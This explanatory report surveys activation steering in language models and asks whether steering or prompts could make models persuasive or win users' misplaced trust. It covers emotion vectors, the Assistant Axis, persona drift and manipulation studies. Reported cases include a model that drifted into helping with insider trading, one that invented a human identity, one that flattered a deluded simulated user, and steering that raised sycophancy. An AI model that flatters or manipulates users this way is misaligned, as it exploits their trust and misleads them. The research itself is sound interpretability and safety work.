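# Steering a language model's internal representations to persuade users or win misplaced trust

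## What does it mean to steer a model's internal representations?

A language model is a program that continues text, and assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on one. To turn input text into output text, the model computes a huge number of intermediate values. Some patterns among those values correspond to familiar concepts, such as a mood, a language or a landmark. Steering a model's internal representations means strengthening or weakening such a pattern while the model runs, to change what it writes. *Aggregate and conquer* (Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier demonstration in which researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, modified the internal activity associated with the Golden Gate Bridge, and Claude's answers began to revolve around the bridge.

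Steering a model's warmth, certainty or agreement could do more harm than making it talk too much about a bridge, because people rely on such cues when they decide whom to believe. If someone can make a model sound more confident without making its answers more accurate, users may believe it more than they should. Whether that happens depends on how people respond as well as on how the model behaves, and this report looks at the model first.

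### From text to activations

A model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An embedding step turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers, each of which turns them into new lists of the same length. After the last layer, a readout step converts the result into a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary. The program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

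An activation is the list of numbers that the model computes for one token at one layer. In a large model the list has thousands of entries, so you can picture it as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A message of 100 tokens in a model with 32 layers produces 3,200 of these points.

Layers mostly add to what is already there. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small network (the "multilayer perceptron", or MLP), which transforms each token's list separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, write out the arithmetic. Leaving aside some rescaling, and writing h for the activation that enters the layer:

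u = h + Attention(h)

new h = u + MLP(u)

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, a description that dates back to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). Steering is possible because a vector (a list of numbers as long as the activation) added halfway up the stack stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it, and every later layer takes it as part of its input. Attention can also carry the vector's effects to later tokens. Because all the layers share one channel, *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) treats a direction found at one layer as a direction in the whole stream.

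### A trait as a direction

According to Barez and colleagues, a single entry in the list often responds to several unrelated concepts, so there usually isn't one entry for warmth and another for certainty. Researchers therefore look for a direction, a line through activation space along which a concept or trait appears to vary. A direction may involve every entry a little. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that such directions exist. Its strong version is that every concept has one. The weak version, that only some concepts do, has decent support, though Barez and colleagues also list counterexamples and treat the hypothesis as an approximation that holds in some settings.

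The simplest way to find a direction is to subtract two averages. Collect texts that show the trait, say warm replies, and similar texts that don't. Run both sets through the model, record the activation at the same layer each time, and take the difference:

v = mean(with trait) − mean(without trait)

Why should this pick out the trait? Suppose each activation is a sum, h = s·d + e, where d is the trait's direction, s is how much of the trait the text has, and e is everything else (topic, grammar, length). Averaging each set and subtracting gives

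v = (mean s with − mean s without)·d + (mean e with − mean e without)

If the two sets are similar in everything except the trait, the second bracket is close to zero and v points along d. Otherwise, their other differences become part of v. For example, if the warm replies are also longer, v will partly reflect length.

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories in which a character feels a given emotion. They used 171 emotion words, with 1,200 stories for each. For each story, they averaged the activations from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. They then subtracted the average over all emotions to get a vector for each emotion. Things unrelated to emotion still sometimes moved the activations along these vectors, so the researchers found the main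 ways in which activations vary in emotionally neutral text and removed those from the vectors.

Other recipes are much cruder. A beginner's guide, *Implementing activation steering*, makes its vector by subtracting the activation for the word "Hate" from the activation for "Love". *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes two standard methods. Activation Addition uses one contrasting pair and adds the vector at one token position. Contrastive Activation Addition averages over many pairs and adds the result at every token the model generates.

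Once there is a vector, the edit takes one line:

h′ = h + a·v

The vector v is now a steering vector, and the multiplier a is the steering strength. A positive a gives more of the trait and a negative a gives less. Activation capping, a proposed defence, chooses a so that the activation stays within a set range. Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025) point out in *In-Distribution Steering* that a fixed strength can be too weak for one prompt and too strong for another, and that too strong a push takes activations outside the range the model normally produces, where its text may become incoherent. Strengths are also easy to misread across papers, because the same a means a bigger push if v is longer. Sofroniew and colleagues state theirs relative to the average length of an activation at that layer, which seems more useful.

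The last piece of arithmetic is the projection, a number saying how far an activation lies along the direction. Multiply the matching entries of h and v, add up the products, and divide by the length of v:

p = (h · v) / |v|

Adding a·v raises the projection by exactly a times the length of v. It leaves everything at right angles to v alone.

Suppose, as an invented example, that each activation has only two numbers, and that the average activation is (3, 1) for warm texts and (1, 1) for neutral ones. The difference between them is v = (2, 0), which has length 2, and an activation's projection onto v is its first number. An ordinary request produces the activation (1.2, 0.8), whose projection of 1.2 is close to the neutral average of 1.

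| | Activation | Projection on v |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request | (1.2, 0.8) | 1.2 |
| Request with a sentence asking for warmth | (2.4, 0.9) | 2.4 |
| Ordinary request, plus 0.6v | (2.4, 0.8) | 2.4 |

The prompt and the vector produce the same projection but different activations, because the prompt also moved the second number from 0.8 to 0.9. The difference is trivial here, but a real model has thousands of other numbers, and later layers take all of them as input. Two interventions can therefore produce the same "warmth" projection and still lead to different replies. Steering too strongly is also a problem. With a = 5, the activation becomes (11.2, 0.8), which is far from any activation in either set of texts.

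### Reading a representation and changing it

Computing a projection changes nothing in the model. It is a way of reading a representation, and there are others.

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property from activations. To build one, someone labels activations (for example, as warm or not warm) and fits the classifier to them, often with logistic regression. In the invented example, the obvious probe would set its threshold at 2, midway between the averages of 3 and 1. The ordinary request falls below the threshold and both steered versions fall above it, so this probe would detect the change but not which intervention caused it.

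People tend to infer too much from a probe's accuracy. High accuracy shows that the information is present, but Barez and colleagues stress that it does not show that the model uses it. The probe may have picked up something that merely correlates with the property, or later layers may ignore the information. A flexible enough probe can even do well on noise, so the survey recommends fitting the same kind of probe to random labels and reporting how much better it does on the real ones.

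To find out whether the model uses the information, one has to intervene. One test deletes the projection and looks at what happens to the output:

h′ = h − p·v/|v|

In the example, this deletion turns (1.2, 0.8) into (0, 0.8). If the output changes, the deleted part was contributing something, provided the deletion didn't disrupt anything else. An unchanged output is inconclusive, because the model may hold the same information elsewhere.

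Probes need someone to pick a property beforehand. A sparse autoencoder doesn't. This is a second network that learns to rebuild each activation h as a sum of directions from a large dictionary, using only a few of them at a time. Training minimises, on average,

‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where z lists how active each dictionary entry is and D(z) is the rebuilt activation. The first term penalises bad reconstruction and the second penalises having much active at once, with λ setting the balance. Each entry is a "feature". To put a name to a feature, a researcher (or another model) looks at the texts that activate it most and guesses what they have in common. Barez and colleagues warn that many features may be illusory or play no causal role, so a feature with the label "flattery" still needs the same test as any other direction. Does adding it make the model flatter people?

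Sofroniew and colleagues both read and changed the internal representations of Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities and turned the choices into Elo scores, the rating system chess players use. Activities with a higher projection on the "blissful" vector tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.71), while those with a higher projection on the "hostile" vector tended to score lower (−0.74). These correlations could have been a coincidence of wording, so the researchers added the vectors to the activations for half of the activities, at a strength of 0.5, and compared scores. "Blissful" raised them by 212 points on average and "hostile" lowered them by 303, which shows that the vectors influence what this model writes. The experiment had no human users, so it didn't test whether anyone would find the steered model more convincing.

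### Two routes and who can take them

There are two ways to move an activation along a direction. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) calls them input-level and representation-level interventions. Input steering and vector steering are shorter names for roughly the same two methods.

Input steering works through text alone. The text can be a system prompt (a company's standing instructions, placed before the conversation), a user's message, or a document that the model retrieves. The text needn't mention the trait. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote one test message in the voice of someone with no savings and an eviction notice. The message never used the word "desperate", but the model's activations still lined up with the "desperate" vector. Anyone who can get text in front of a model can attempt input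 steering, including people who have no relationship with the company that runs the model.

Vector steering edits a model's activations directly, which requires access to the running model. The company that operates the model has this access, as does anyone who downloads a model with public weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and runs it on their own machine. A person typing into a chat window does not. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) lists leaving the weights unchanged as one of the method's advantages, along with low cost and a modest need for data. Removing the vector restores the original model. Steering also leaves no text behind, whereas an auditor could ask for and read a system prompt, even one the user never sees.

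The word "steering" can cause confusion because in experiments on manipulation it sometimes means only an instruction in the prompt. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, compares "explicit steering" with "non-explicit steering". Both use system prompts rather than vectors added to the model's activations. Both prompts give the model a hidden goal, but only the explicit one tells it to use manipulative tactics.

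### Persuasion, manipulation and misplaced trust

Persuasion is an attempt to change someone's beliefs or actions through communication. The attempt and its effect need separate measurements. Akbulut and colleagues count how often a model uses manipulative tactics (propensity) and separately measure how far people's beliefs and behaviour shift (efficacy). Across 10,101 participants, propensity did not consistently predict efficacy. So even if a vector fills a model's replies with flattery, those replies may not persuade anyone.

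Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their reasoning. Akbulut and colleagues contrast it with rational persuasion, which offers facts and reasons and succeeds only if they hold up when the listener examines them. They also distinguish it from coercion, which forcibly restricts someone's options. They treat deception, which means deliberately causing a false belief, as one kind of manipulation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes manipulation slightly differently, as influencing someone to achieve a goal "without their full awareness or understanding".

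The choice between these definitions matters for steering. If a company adds a warmth vector to a model that sells insurance, and every sentence the model writes is true, this still looks like manipulation on the awareness test, because the customers don't know about the vector. On the reasoning test, it depends on whether the tone or the facts persuaded them, which is hard to find out. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) accepts that the reasoning test handles standard cases, such as prompting an AI to guilt-trip someone into a donation, but objects that it misses some manipulation and also condemns innocent influence. People often take each other's word for things without consciously reasoning about it, for example, and that is hardly manipulation. No definition seems to classify every case correctly, so it is usually safer to go by what an experiment measured than by the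 term in its title.

*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) separates trust, a state of mind, from reliance, which is something people do. A person in a hurry, for example, may follow advice they don't much trust. The paper defines overreliance as relying on a model more than its capabilities warrant, for instance by accepting a wrong answer. Misplaced trust is similar, and means relying on a model more than its accuracy or honesty warrants. The healthy alternative is what Lee and See call calibrated trust, in which a person's confidence matches what the system can and cannot do (*Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education*, 2026). Trust can also be too low, so a vector that made people trust a good model a bit more would not necessarily do harm.

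*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) takes a causal criterion from older research on automation: trust is warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it. The usual test varies how trustworthy the system is and checks whether reliance follows. With steering, researchers could run the reverse test, holding accuracy fixed while making the model warmer and checking whether people rely on it more. If they do, something other than accuracy is causing the increase. The causal criterion is stricter than counting mistakes, because it also rules out trust from someone who accepts a correct answer only because it sounded kind. That person isn't harmed this time, but would presumably have accepted a wrong answer in the same tone.

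### From the input to the user

The worry that steering could persuade users or win misplaced trust depends on a chain of causes. A prompt or document shifts the model's activations along some direction, that shift changes what the model writes, and the new reply changes what a person believes or does, or how much they rely on the model. Vector steering skips the first step by changing the activations directly.

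Few experiments follow the whole path from text to activations to output to the people who read it. Sofroniew and colleagues study the steps from text to activations and from activations to output. Akbulut and colleagues study the steps from a system prompt to the model's replies and from those replies to participants, but don't measure the model's activations. The two studies can't simply be combined, because they used different models (Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro) and participants in the second never read the output that changed in the first.

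Even a study covering all four links could lead to the wrong conclusion. Suppose a prompt raises the projection on warmth, the replies become warmer, and users believe more of what they read. The prompt will also have changed many other things inside the model, like the second number in the invented example, and any of those might be responsible. A better design would keep the prompt but subtract the increase in the warmth projection, taking (2.4, 0.9) back to (1.2, 0.9), and then show people the replies. If they are just as convinced, the extra movement along the warmth direction wasn't what persuaded them.

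## How does ordinary text change what is active inside a model?

A model processes a whole message before it writes the first word of its reply. By then, the message may have moved the model's activations far along a direction such as sadness or warmth. Input steering relies on this effect, but it also happens unintentionally in ordinary conversations. Researchers have studied how text changes activations by comparing the effects of different texts on the same model. They have mostly used scripted messages or simulated users, so their results concern the model and its replies rather than how people react.

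### How context reaches the start of a reply

Suppose a user writes, "My dog died this morning. What should I do with his bed?" The chat program labels each speaker, and in the format that Sofroniew and colleagues use for Claude, the last token before the reply is the colon after "Assistant". The embedding step turns that colon into the same list of numbers whether the user's dog has died or the user wants a pasta recipe. The MLP in each layer works on one token at a time, so it can't bring in information from other tokens. If the activation at the colon differs between the two conversations, the difference must come through attention.

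Attention works in three steps. From each token's activation, the layer computes a query, a key and a value, which are three further lists of numbers. It then compares the colon's query with the keys of the colon itself and all earlier tokens, and turns the results into weights that add up to 1. A closer match gets a larger weight. Finally, it adds up the values in proportion to their weights:

Attention at token t = Σⱼ wⱼ · (value of token j)

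The layer adds this sum to the colon's activation. (Real layers run many copies of the process side by side, with different queries, keys and values.) Because projection is also just multiplying and adding, the colon's projection on any direction changes by the weighted sum of the values' projections:

change in p = Σⱼ wⱼ · pⱼ

In an invented example, the value for "died" has a projection of 6 on a "sad" direction, the value for "dog" has a projection of 1 and the rest have 0. If the colon's weights are 0.3 on "died" and 0.2 on "dog", its projection on "sad" rises by 0.3 × 6 + 0.2 × 1 = 2 before the model has written anything.

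The next layer repeats the process with the updated activations. The activation for "bed" may now reflect that its owner is dead, so the colon's activation can incorporate that combined meaning instead of a single sad word. Once the model starts writing, each new token can draw on the earlier ones in the same way.

A model processes system prompts, user messages and retrieved documents this way, as one sequence of tokens. Training can teach it to treat them differently, but they don't pass through separate channels, so a document's tone can still affect the start of the reply.

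### Emotions that the text never names

The best evidence that ordinary text changes what is active inside a commercial model comes from the 171 emotion vectors that Sofroniew and colleagues built for Claude Sonnet 4.5 from short stories. The stories covered 100 topics, with 12 stories per topic for each emotion, so that no vector would just represent a subject such as funerals. The researchers also corrected the vectors for patterns in emotionally neutral text, but the findings were similar without this correction. They mostly worked at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

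As a first check, the researchers ran the model on a large collection of unrelated documents. The passages with the highest projections on each vector illustrated the emotion it was meant to represent. The vectors vary most along a direction that roughly separates pleasant emotions from unpleasant ones, and their positions along it correlate at 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant those emotions are.

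Next they wrote 12 messages that each suggest an emotion without naming it, and measured the activation at the colon. A message about a daughter's first steps lined up with "happy", and one about forgetting a mother's birthday lined up with "guilty". All 12 also activated the "loving" vector, even the one from a furious employee whose coworker had taken credit for their work.

Words like "eviction" and "birthday" have emotional associations of their own, so the researchers tested whether the vectors respond only to vocabulary by using templates in which only a number changes. In one, a user has just taken some Tylenol (a brand of paracetamol), feels great, has no more pain and wants help getting more. The dose is either 1,000 mg, which is safe, or 8,000 mg, which is life-threatening. Early layers show no clear difference between the two versions at the digit. In later layers, the "terrified"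 projection is higher for the larger dose, and the gap is especially clear at the colon.

The user sounds equally cheerful in both versions, so the vector isn't responding to the user's tone. The two messages differ by only one digit, so that digit must have caused the difference in activations. The test doesn't show whether the "terrified" activation then changes the reply.

Another pair of messages shows how earlier context affects the representation of later text. A user says that things with their partner have been "really good" or "really hard" lately, then describes an anniversary party in identical words. In the early layers, the two versions differ mainly at the changed word. In the later layers, they still differ during the description of the party, and the "happy" projection at the colon is much higher in the "good" version. Later layers also account for negation. When a user says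 they are not feeling some emotion, the projection for that emotion is high in early layers, where the emotion word dominates, and drops almost to zero in later ones.

Sofroniew and colleagues found that emotion projections at the colon before the reply predicted those over the reply itself. They used eight messages where a good reply would differ in mood from the user, such as one from someone who had put all their retirement savings into a cryptocurrency, and had the model write 20 tokens of each reply. Projections at the colon correlated at 0.87 with the average projections over the reply, compared with 0.59 for projections at the end of the user's message. The projections at those two points barely correlated with each other (0.11), so the projections at the colon didn't just reflect the user's mood.

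These correlations come from only eight messages, and they could arise because the colon and the reply share the same context. The causal evidence that activations affect output comes from adding the vectors directly, which changed the model's stated preferences and, in other experiments, how sycophantic it was.

The emotion vectors follow whichever emotion is relevant to the current phrase. The researchers also looked for a lasting mood, such as sadness that continues through a conversation after one sad message, and didn't find one. A classifier trained to detect a character's emotion, even when the character hides it or talks about something else, reached accuracies of 39% to 83%, when guessing would give 7%. But on ordinary documents, the passages it responded to most had little emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of its training data. Earlier emotions can still affect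 later text, because the model's attention can go back to the tokens where they appeared. An emotional passage in a retrieved document could therefore have little visible effect on the vectors while the user asks about something else, and still affect a reply ten messages later.

### Why a prompt does more than add a vector

Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, tested whether a prompt does more than move activations along a direction. They gave models the same content with two different questions. For example, they asked "What topic is this text about?" and then "What emotion does this text express?" about 1,920 short stories. They recorded the activation at the last token before the answer, so each question gave a cloud of points in activation space, with one point per story. They then looked for the simplest rule that moves the first cloud onto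 the second.

They tried five kinds of rule, each of which includes the earlier ones as special cases. A later rule therefore does at least as well as an earlier one on the data used to fit them. In the table, x is an activation under the first question, and m and b are the centres of the first and second clouds. In the first row only, b is instead the distance and direction between the centres.

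| Rule | Formula | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Shift | x + b | Move every point by the same amount |
| Rotation with scaling | b + c(x − m)Q | Also turn or reflect the cloud, and resize it evenly |
| Axis-wise scaling | b + (x − m)QD | Also stretch each axis by a different factor |
| Affine | b + (x − m)M | Also mix any dimension into any other |
| Nonlinear | b + g(x − m) | Also bend the cloud, using a small neural network g |

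The shift is the same operation as adding a steering vector. Its best-fitting b is the difference between two averages, which is the standard way to compute a steering vector.

Cheng and Kriegeskorte fitted the rules in six open models, three that take only text (OPT-2.7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B) and three that also take images (BLIP-2, LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen3-VL). Their six datasets vary in emotion, writing style, artistic style, numbers and the people in a photo. They fitted each rule on four-fifths of the items and scored it on the rest:

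R² = 1 − (squared distance left after applying the rule) / (squared distance before)

An R² of 1 means the rule explains the whole change, and 0 means it's no better than leaving the activations alone. The shift explained the largest share of the change, especially in early layers. Letting the rule mix dimensions (the affine step) added the second-largest share, followed by rotation. Axis-wise scaling and bending added the least. This order held for all six kinds of question pair. So a prompt acts mostly like an added vector, as measured by the size of the change.

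That can be misleading, because a shift leaves the distance between any two stories exactly as it was:

(x₁ + b) − (x₂ + b) = x₁ − x₂

A happy story about a job should be close to a sad story about a job when the question is about topic, and close to a happy story about a holiday when the question is about emotion. Shifting the cloud of points can't make this change, and neither can rotating and evenly resizing it, because that multiplies all the distances by the same factor. The affine rule was the first to come close to the arrangement that the second question produces. The nonlinear rule came closer still, but it improved on the affine rule by less than the affine rule improved on axis-wise scaling.

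To test whether this affects what the models write, the researchers ran a model on the first question, replaced the activation at the last prompt token in one layer with its transformed version, and checked whether the model went on to answer the second question. For comparison, they also inserted the real activation from the second question.

In one example, they asked LLaVA-OneVision for the capital of France while showing it a photo, then transformed the activation to match the question "How many people are in this image?" Without the intervention, the model answered "Paris" every time. These are its answers for seven photos after the intervention:

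| Photo | Shift | Rotation with scaling | Affine | Real activation from the counting question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| 7 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

The shift got the model to give a number, but it was the same number for every photo. With the rotation, the answers started to depend on the photo. Information about the people must already have been in the "capital of France" activation, but in a form that the later layers weren't using for the answer. The rotation changed it into a form they used.

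The shift worked better when the first question was "Are there people in this image?" The model then answered "five" and "four" for photos 4 and 5, though it still answered "no" for the two empty ones. My guess is that a yes-or-no question about people already brings the count close to the answer. More generally, one vector can have quite different effects depending on what the model was doing beforehand.

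Across models and datasets, each richer rule brought the answers closer to those for the second question. This replacement test is causal, whereas the R² scores only describe how activations differ.

These results all concern questions with definite answers. A shift might work better for making every reply warmer than for counting people, because warmth is more like making the same change to every input, but Cheng and Kriegeskorte didn't test tone. They also intervened at only one token in one layer. Even the shift depends partly on the material. When they fitted the rules to emotional stories in Llama 3 8B and applied them to passages in different writing styles, the shift explained much less of the change in deeper layers.

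### A direction for the assistant character

Text can also change which character a model is playing. Companies train chat models to play a helpful assistant, but they can also play pirates and ghosts if asked. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, looking for a direction that separates the assistant from other characters.

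They started with 275 roles, such as editor, jester and oracle. For each role they had five system prompts and 240 questions, which gives 1,200 replies. Another language model judged whether each reply fully played the role, partly played it or didn't play it at all, and the researchers discarded the replies that didn't. They averaged the activations over the remaining replies to get a vector for each role. They also collected 1,200 replies to the same questions from the model behaving normally. The Assistant Axis is the difference:

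axis = mean(normal assistant) − mean(fully played roles)

A high projection on this axis means the model is close to its usual character. Because the researchers subtracted an average over so many roles, the axis is less likely to reflect one particular character.

They had reason to think the Assistant Axis was important before they defined it. The direction along which the role vectors vary most was nearly the same in all three models, with consultants and reviewers at one end and bards and ghosts at the other. The normal assistant was almost at the edge of the first group. At the middle layer, the cosine similarity between this direction and the Assistant Axis was above 0.71 in every model (1 would mean that they point the same way).

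Lu and colleagues then added vectors along the axis to test whether the axis affects behaviour. Pushing the models away from the assistant end made them more likely to stop identifying as an AI. Qwen, for instance, made up a human name and years of work experience. Stronger pushes often led to mystical, theatrical prose. Pushing towards the assistant end made the models less likely to comply with harmful requests that came with instructions to play a villain. So the axis has a causal effect on replies, at least when someone edits the activations.

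### Which conversations cause drift

Persona drift is movement away from the assistant end during a conversation. To see when it happens without any vector, Lu and colleagues had other language models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns. They ran 100 conversations of each of four kinds: coding, writing, therapy-like talks and philosophical discussions about AI. They repeated the experiment with three different models as the user, in case one of them behaved unusually.

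In coding conversations, all three models stayed close to the assistant end. They drifted away when the simulated user worked through emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature. They were mostly stable in writing conversations, although Gemma drifted somewhat, probably because users asked it to write in particular voices. Lu and colleagues plot the drift as curves but don't quantify it, and the curves for different models aren't on a common scale. The evidence therefore supports ranking kinds of conversation by drift better than estimating how far a typical one moves a model.

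To test how well user messages predict a model's position, they converted 15,000 messages into lists of numbers that summarise their meaning, then used regression to predict the position of the next reply. The messages explained 53% to 77% of the variation in that position, but only 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous reply. Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits tended to be followed by replies near the assistant end. Emotional disclosures, demands that the model describe its experiences and requests for a specific authorial voice tended to be followed by replies further away.

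Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position depends mostly on the latest message rather than on where it was before. This is plausible, but the regression is correlational and doesn't prove it. A coding question and a confession differ in both their wording and the kind of conversation they belong to, so some of that 53% to 77% may come from the conversation as a whole. Successive messages in one conversation also tend to be alike, which leaves less change for the messages to predict. A better test would keep the last message fixed and change the conversation before it.

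In its summary of the research, Anthropic describes the models as drifting steadily in therapy-like and philosophical conversations. Both accounts could be right if the simulated users' messages became more emotional or more probing over time. One case study also suggests that drift is reversible. Qwen began by playing an information broker who helps with insider trading, then moved back towards the assistant end after a series of requests for ordinary explanations. It had complied with the earlier unethical requests, but when the user next asked about getting a fake passport, it refused about half the time.

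The speed of drift may depend on the model. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to compare Gemma 3 4B when it answered as the assistant, played a role and wrote a story. They also wrote 7,500 emotional messages to the assistant by rewriting 100 everyday ones with 25 emotions, directed at the model, the user or a third person. Some features separated the ordinary assistant from a state they call "Immersive Simulation Mode", in which the model is immersed in a role or story. Strong emotion from a user sometimes activated this state without any role-play instruction, and the replies became strange and theatrical. Gemma entered it immediately, whereas Llama 3.1 8B drifted into it over several turns. Both models are much smaller than the ones Lu and colleagues studied.

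A therapy-like conversation differs from a coding session in almost every way, so it's hard to say what causes the drift. In *Auditing Framing-Sensitive Behavioral Instability in Large Language Models for Mental Health Interactions*, Bedoui, Greene and Cherkaoui (2026) kept the user's concern the same and changed only its framing. They wrote 653 ambiguous requests for support, each in a basic version and five that framed it differently, for example as record-keeping or as a matter of institutional responsibility. They tested seven small open models and labelled how much each reply read into the user's state of mind. The framing changed the replies, but the paper contradicts itself on whether the record-keeping version increased or reduced this interpretation.

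Bedoui and colleagues' evidence about activations is also weaker than it first appears. Their probes predicted the type of reply with a balanced accuracy of 72% to 83% on a framing they hadn't seen in training, where guessing would give 50%, but a classifier that only counted words in the prompt also did well. The activations also came from the last token of the reply, so the probes may be detecting what the model had already written rather than anything the framing set up beforehand. Sofroniew and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring at the colon before the reply.

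Drift matters for misplaced trust if it makes replies worse when users are most vulnerable. Lu and colleagues found a moderate correlation (0.39 to 0.52) between how far a role had moved the model from the assistant end of the axis and how often it then answered harmful questions. Distance wasn't the only factor, since "angel" and "demon" were about equally far away but "demon" led to more harmful replies. In another case study, a simulated user came to believe they were discovering a new kind of AI mind, and mentioned that their family was worried. Qwen, which had hedged at first, told them, "You're touching the edges of something real." When the researchers replayed the user's messages with activation capping, which kept the model near its usual position on the axis, it went back to hedging. This suggests that the drift helped to cause the flattery, though the evidence is a single conversation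 with a simulated user.

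## Can a prompt do what an added vector does?

Researchers often study a trait by adding a vector for it to a model's activations, but a user or a retrieved document can only supply text. Whether results about vectors carry over to text depends on how similarly the two affect the model. Cheng and Kriegeskorte's experiments suggest that the effects are partly similar, since a prompt mostly shifts activations by a fixed amount but also rearranges them in ways that no single vector can. The studies in this section compare how vectors and text change a model's activations and replies, but none tested whether the replies persuaded anyone.

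### Adding up evidence

Bigelow and colleagues argue that prompts and vectors both change how much probability a model gives to a concept, such as the idea that it is playing a narcissist. They call this probability a belief and describe it with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence. The rule is simplest in terms of odds (a probability of 80% is odds of 4 to 1):

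new odds = prior odds × (probability of the evidence if the concept applies / probability of the evidence if it doesn't)

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. On this account, text supplies evidence, while a vector changes the prior odds (the odds before any evidence).

Why would a vector add a fixed amount to the log-odds? Suppose a simple probe can read the belief from the activation h, so that the log-odds are w·h plus a constant, where w is the list of the probe's weights. Replacing h with h + a·v gives

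w·(h + a·v) + constant = (w·h + constant) + a·(w·v)

The last term is the same for any text. This argument assumes that the concept has a direction and that the model's output follows the same belief as the probe. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) derives a similar result for a simplified language model, in which steering multiplies the probability of each possible next token by the exponential of the steering strength times a number specific to that token. Before the probabilities are rescaled, this also adds a term to the logarithm of each one.

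If every example in the context counted equally, the evidence would grow in proportion to the number of examples, N. Earlier experiments had found diminishing returns, so Bigelow and colleagues raise N to a power below 1. With the letters changed to match the rest of this report, their formula is

log-odds = b + k·a + g·Nᶜ

where b is the starting log-odds, a is the steering strength, k is the effect of one unit of strength, and g and c set how fast the evidence builds up.

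Suppose, as an invented example, that a model almost never flatters users, but the context contains N earlier replies in which it did. Let b = −6, k = 2, g = 1 and c = 0.5, so that the log-odds of flattery are −6 + 2a + √N. The chance that the next reply is flattering is then:

| Earlier flattering replies | No vector | Strength 1 | Strength 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 1.8% | 12% |
| 4 | 1.8% | 12% | 50% |
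| 16 | 12% | 50% | 88% |
| 36 | 50% | 88% | 98% |

A vector of strength 1 raises the chance of flattery by less than 2 percentage points when the prompt contains no examples, and by 38 points when it contains 16. The vector adds 2 to the log-odds in both cases, but this changes a probability near 50% much more than one near 0% or 100%. Someone who tests the vector only in an empty conversation could conclude that it does almost nothing.

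The tipping point comes where the log-odds are zero:

N* = ((−b − k·a) / g)^(1/c)

In the example this is (6 − 2a)², which gives 36 replies without a vector, 16 at strength 1 and 4 at strength 2. So the first unit of steering replaces 20 example replies.

To test the formula, Bigelow and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B whether statements were something it would say. They used five sets of 1,000 questions, with each set about one character type, such as a psychopath or a moral nihilist. "Yes" was the in-character answer to half the questions, so a model couldn't do well by always agreeing. They placed up to 128 questions with in-character answers in the context and added a vector at various strengths. Then they repeatedly fitted the formula to the model's average answers at some strengths and used it to predict the averages at the strengths they had left out.

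The predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities. Smooth curves that all run from near 0 to near 1 tend to correlate well anyway, so the formula's 0.97 correlation with the actual tipping points may be more impressive.

The formula did not hold under very strong steering, though, and the vectors had no clear effect in Phi-4 mini, another small model. The experiments also covered only concepts that are either present or absent, with one-word answers, and a warm conversation about someone's finances is very different.

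### When new evidence arrives

Two interventions can produce the same answer now but have different effects later. Li, Wu and colleagues tested this with coin tosses in *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026). They showed models a record of heads and tails and measured the probability the models gave to heads on the next toss. They also built a vector from the difference between records with 75% heads and records with 25% heads, and added it once, at the last few tokens of a record.

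In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, the vector changed the prediction as much as the real difference between those records did. After the researchers appended 16 new tosses, the real records kept 42% and 43% of their influence on the prediction, but the vector kept at most 12% and 24%. A neutral passage of the same length left the vector's effect in place, so the new tosses must have removed most of it.

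Li and colleagues suggest that these models don't keep a count of their evidence but re-read the text whenever they make a prediction. A vector added once leaves no text to re-read. In the larger Qwen3.8-27B, the vector lasted about as well as a real record: the vector kept 40% of its effect and the record kept 29%. Most of that model's layers carry a running memory instead of looking back at earlier tokens, which might explain the difference from the smaller models, but they steered only one model of this design.

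Bigelow and colleagues kept their vector in place while the model read the examples. According to Li and colleagues, a vector applied this way acts as a fixed offset that new evidence doesn't remove, although enough evidence can outweigh it. So "changing the prior" is a fair description of steering that stays on, but a poor one of a single edit in the two smaller models.

The single edit also had a narrower effect than a change in belief normally would. It changed the predicted next toss but barely changed the answer when Li and colleagues asked for the expected number of heads in the next 100 tosses. Even two texts with the same content can have different effects. A list of 64 tosses and a summary of its totals are equivalent evidence, but in four of six models, 16 new tosses moved the estimate 1.6 to 2.2 times as far after the summary as after the list.

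### Vectors that imitate prompts

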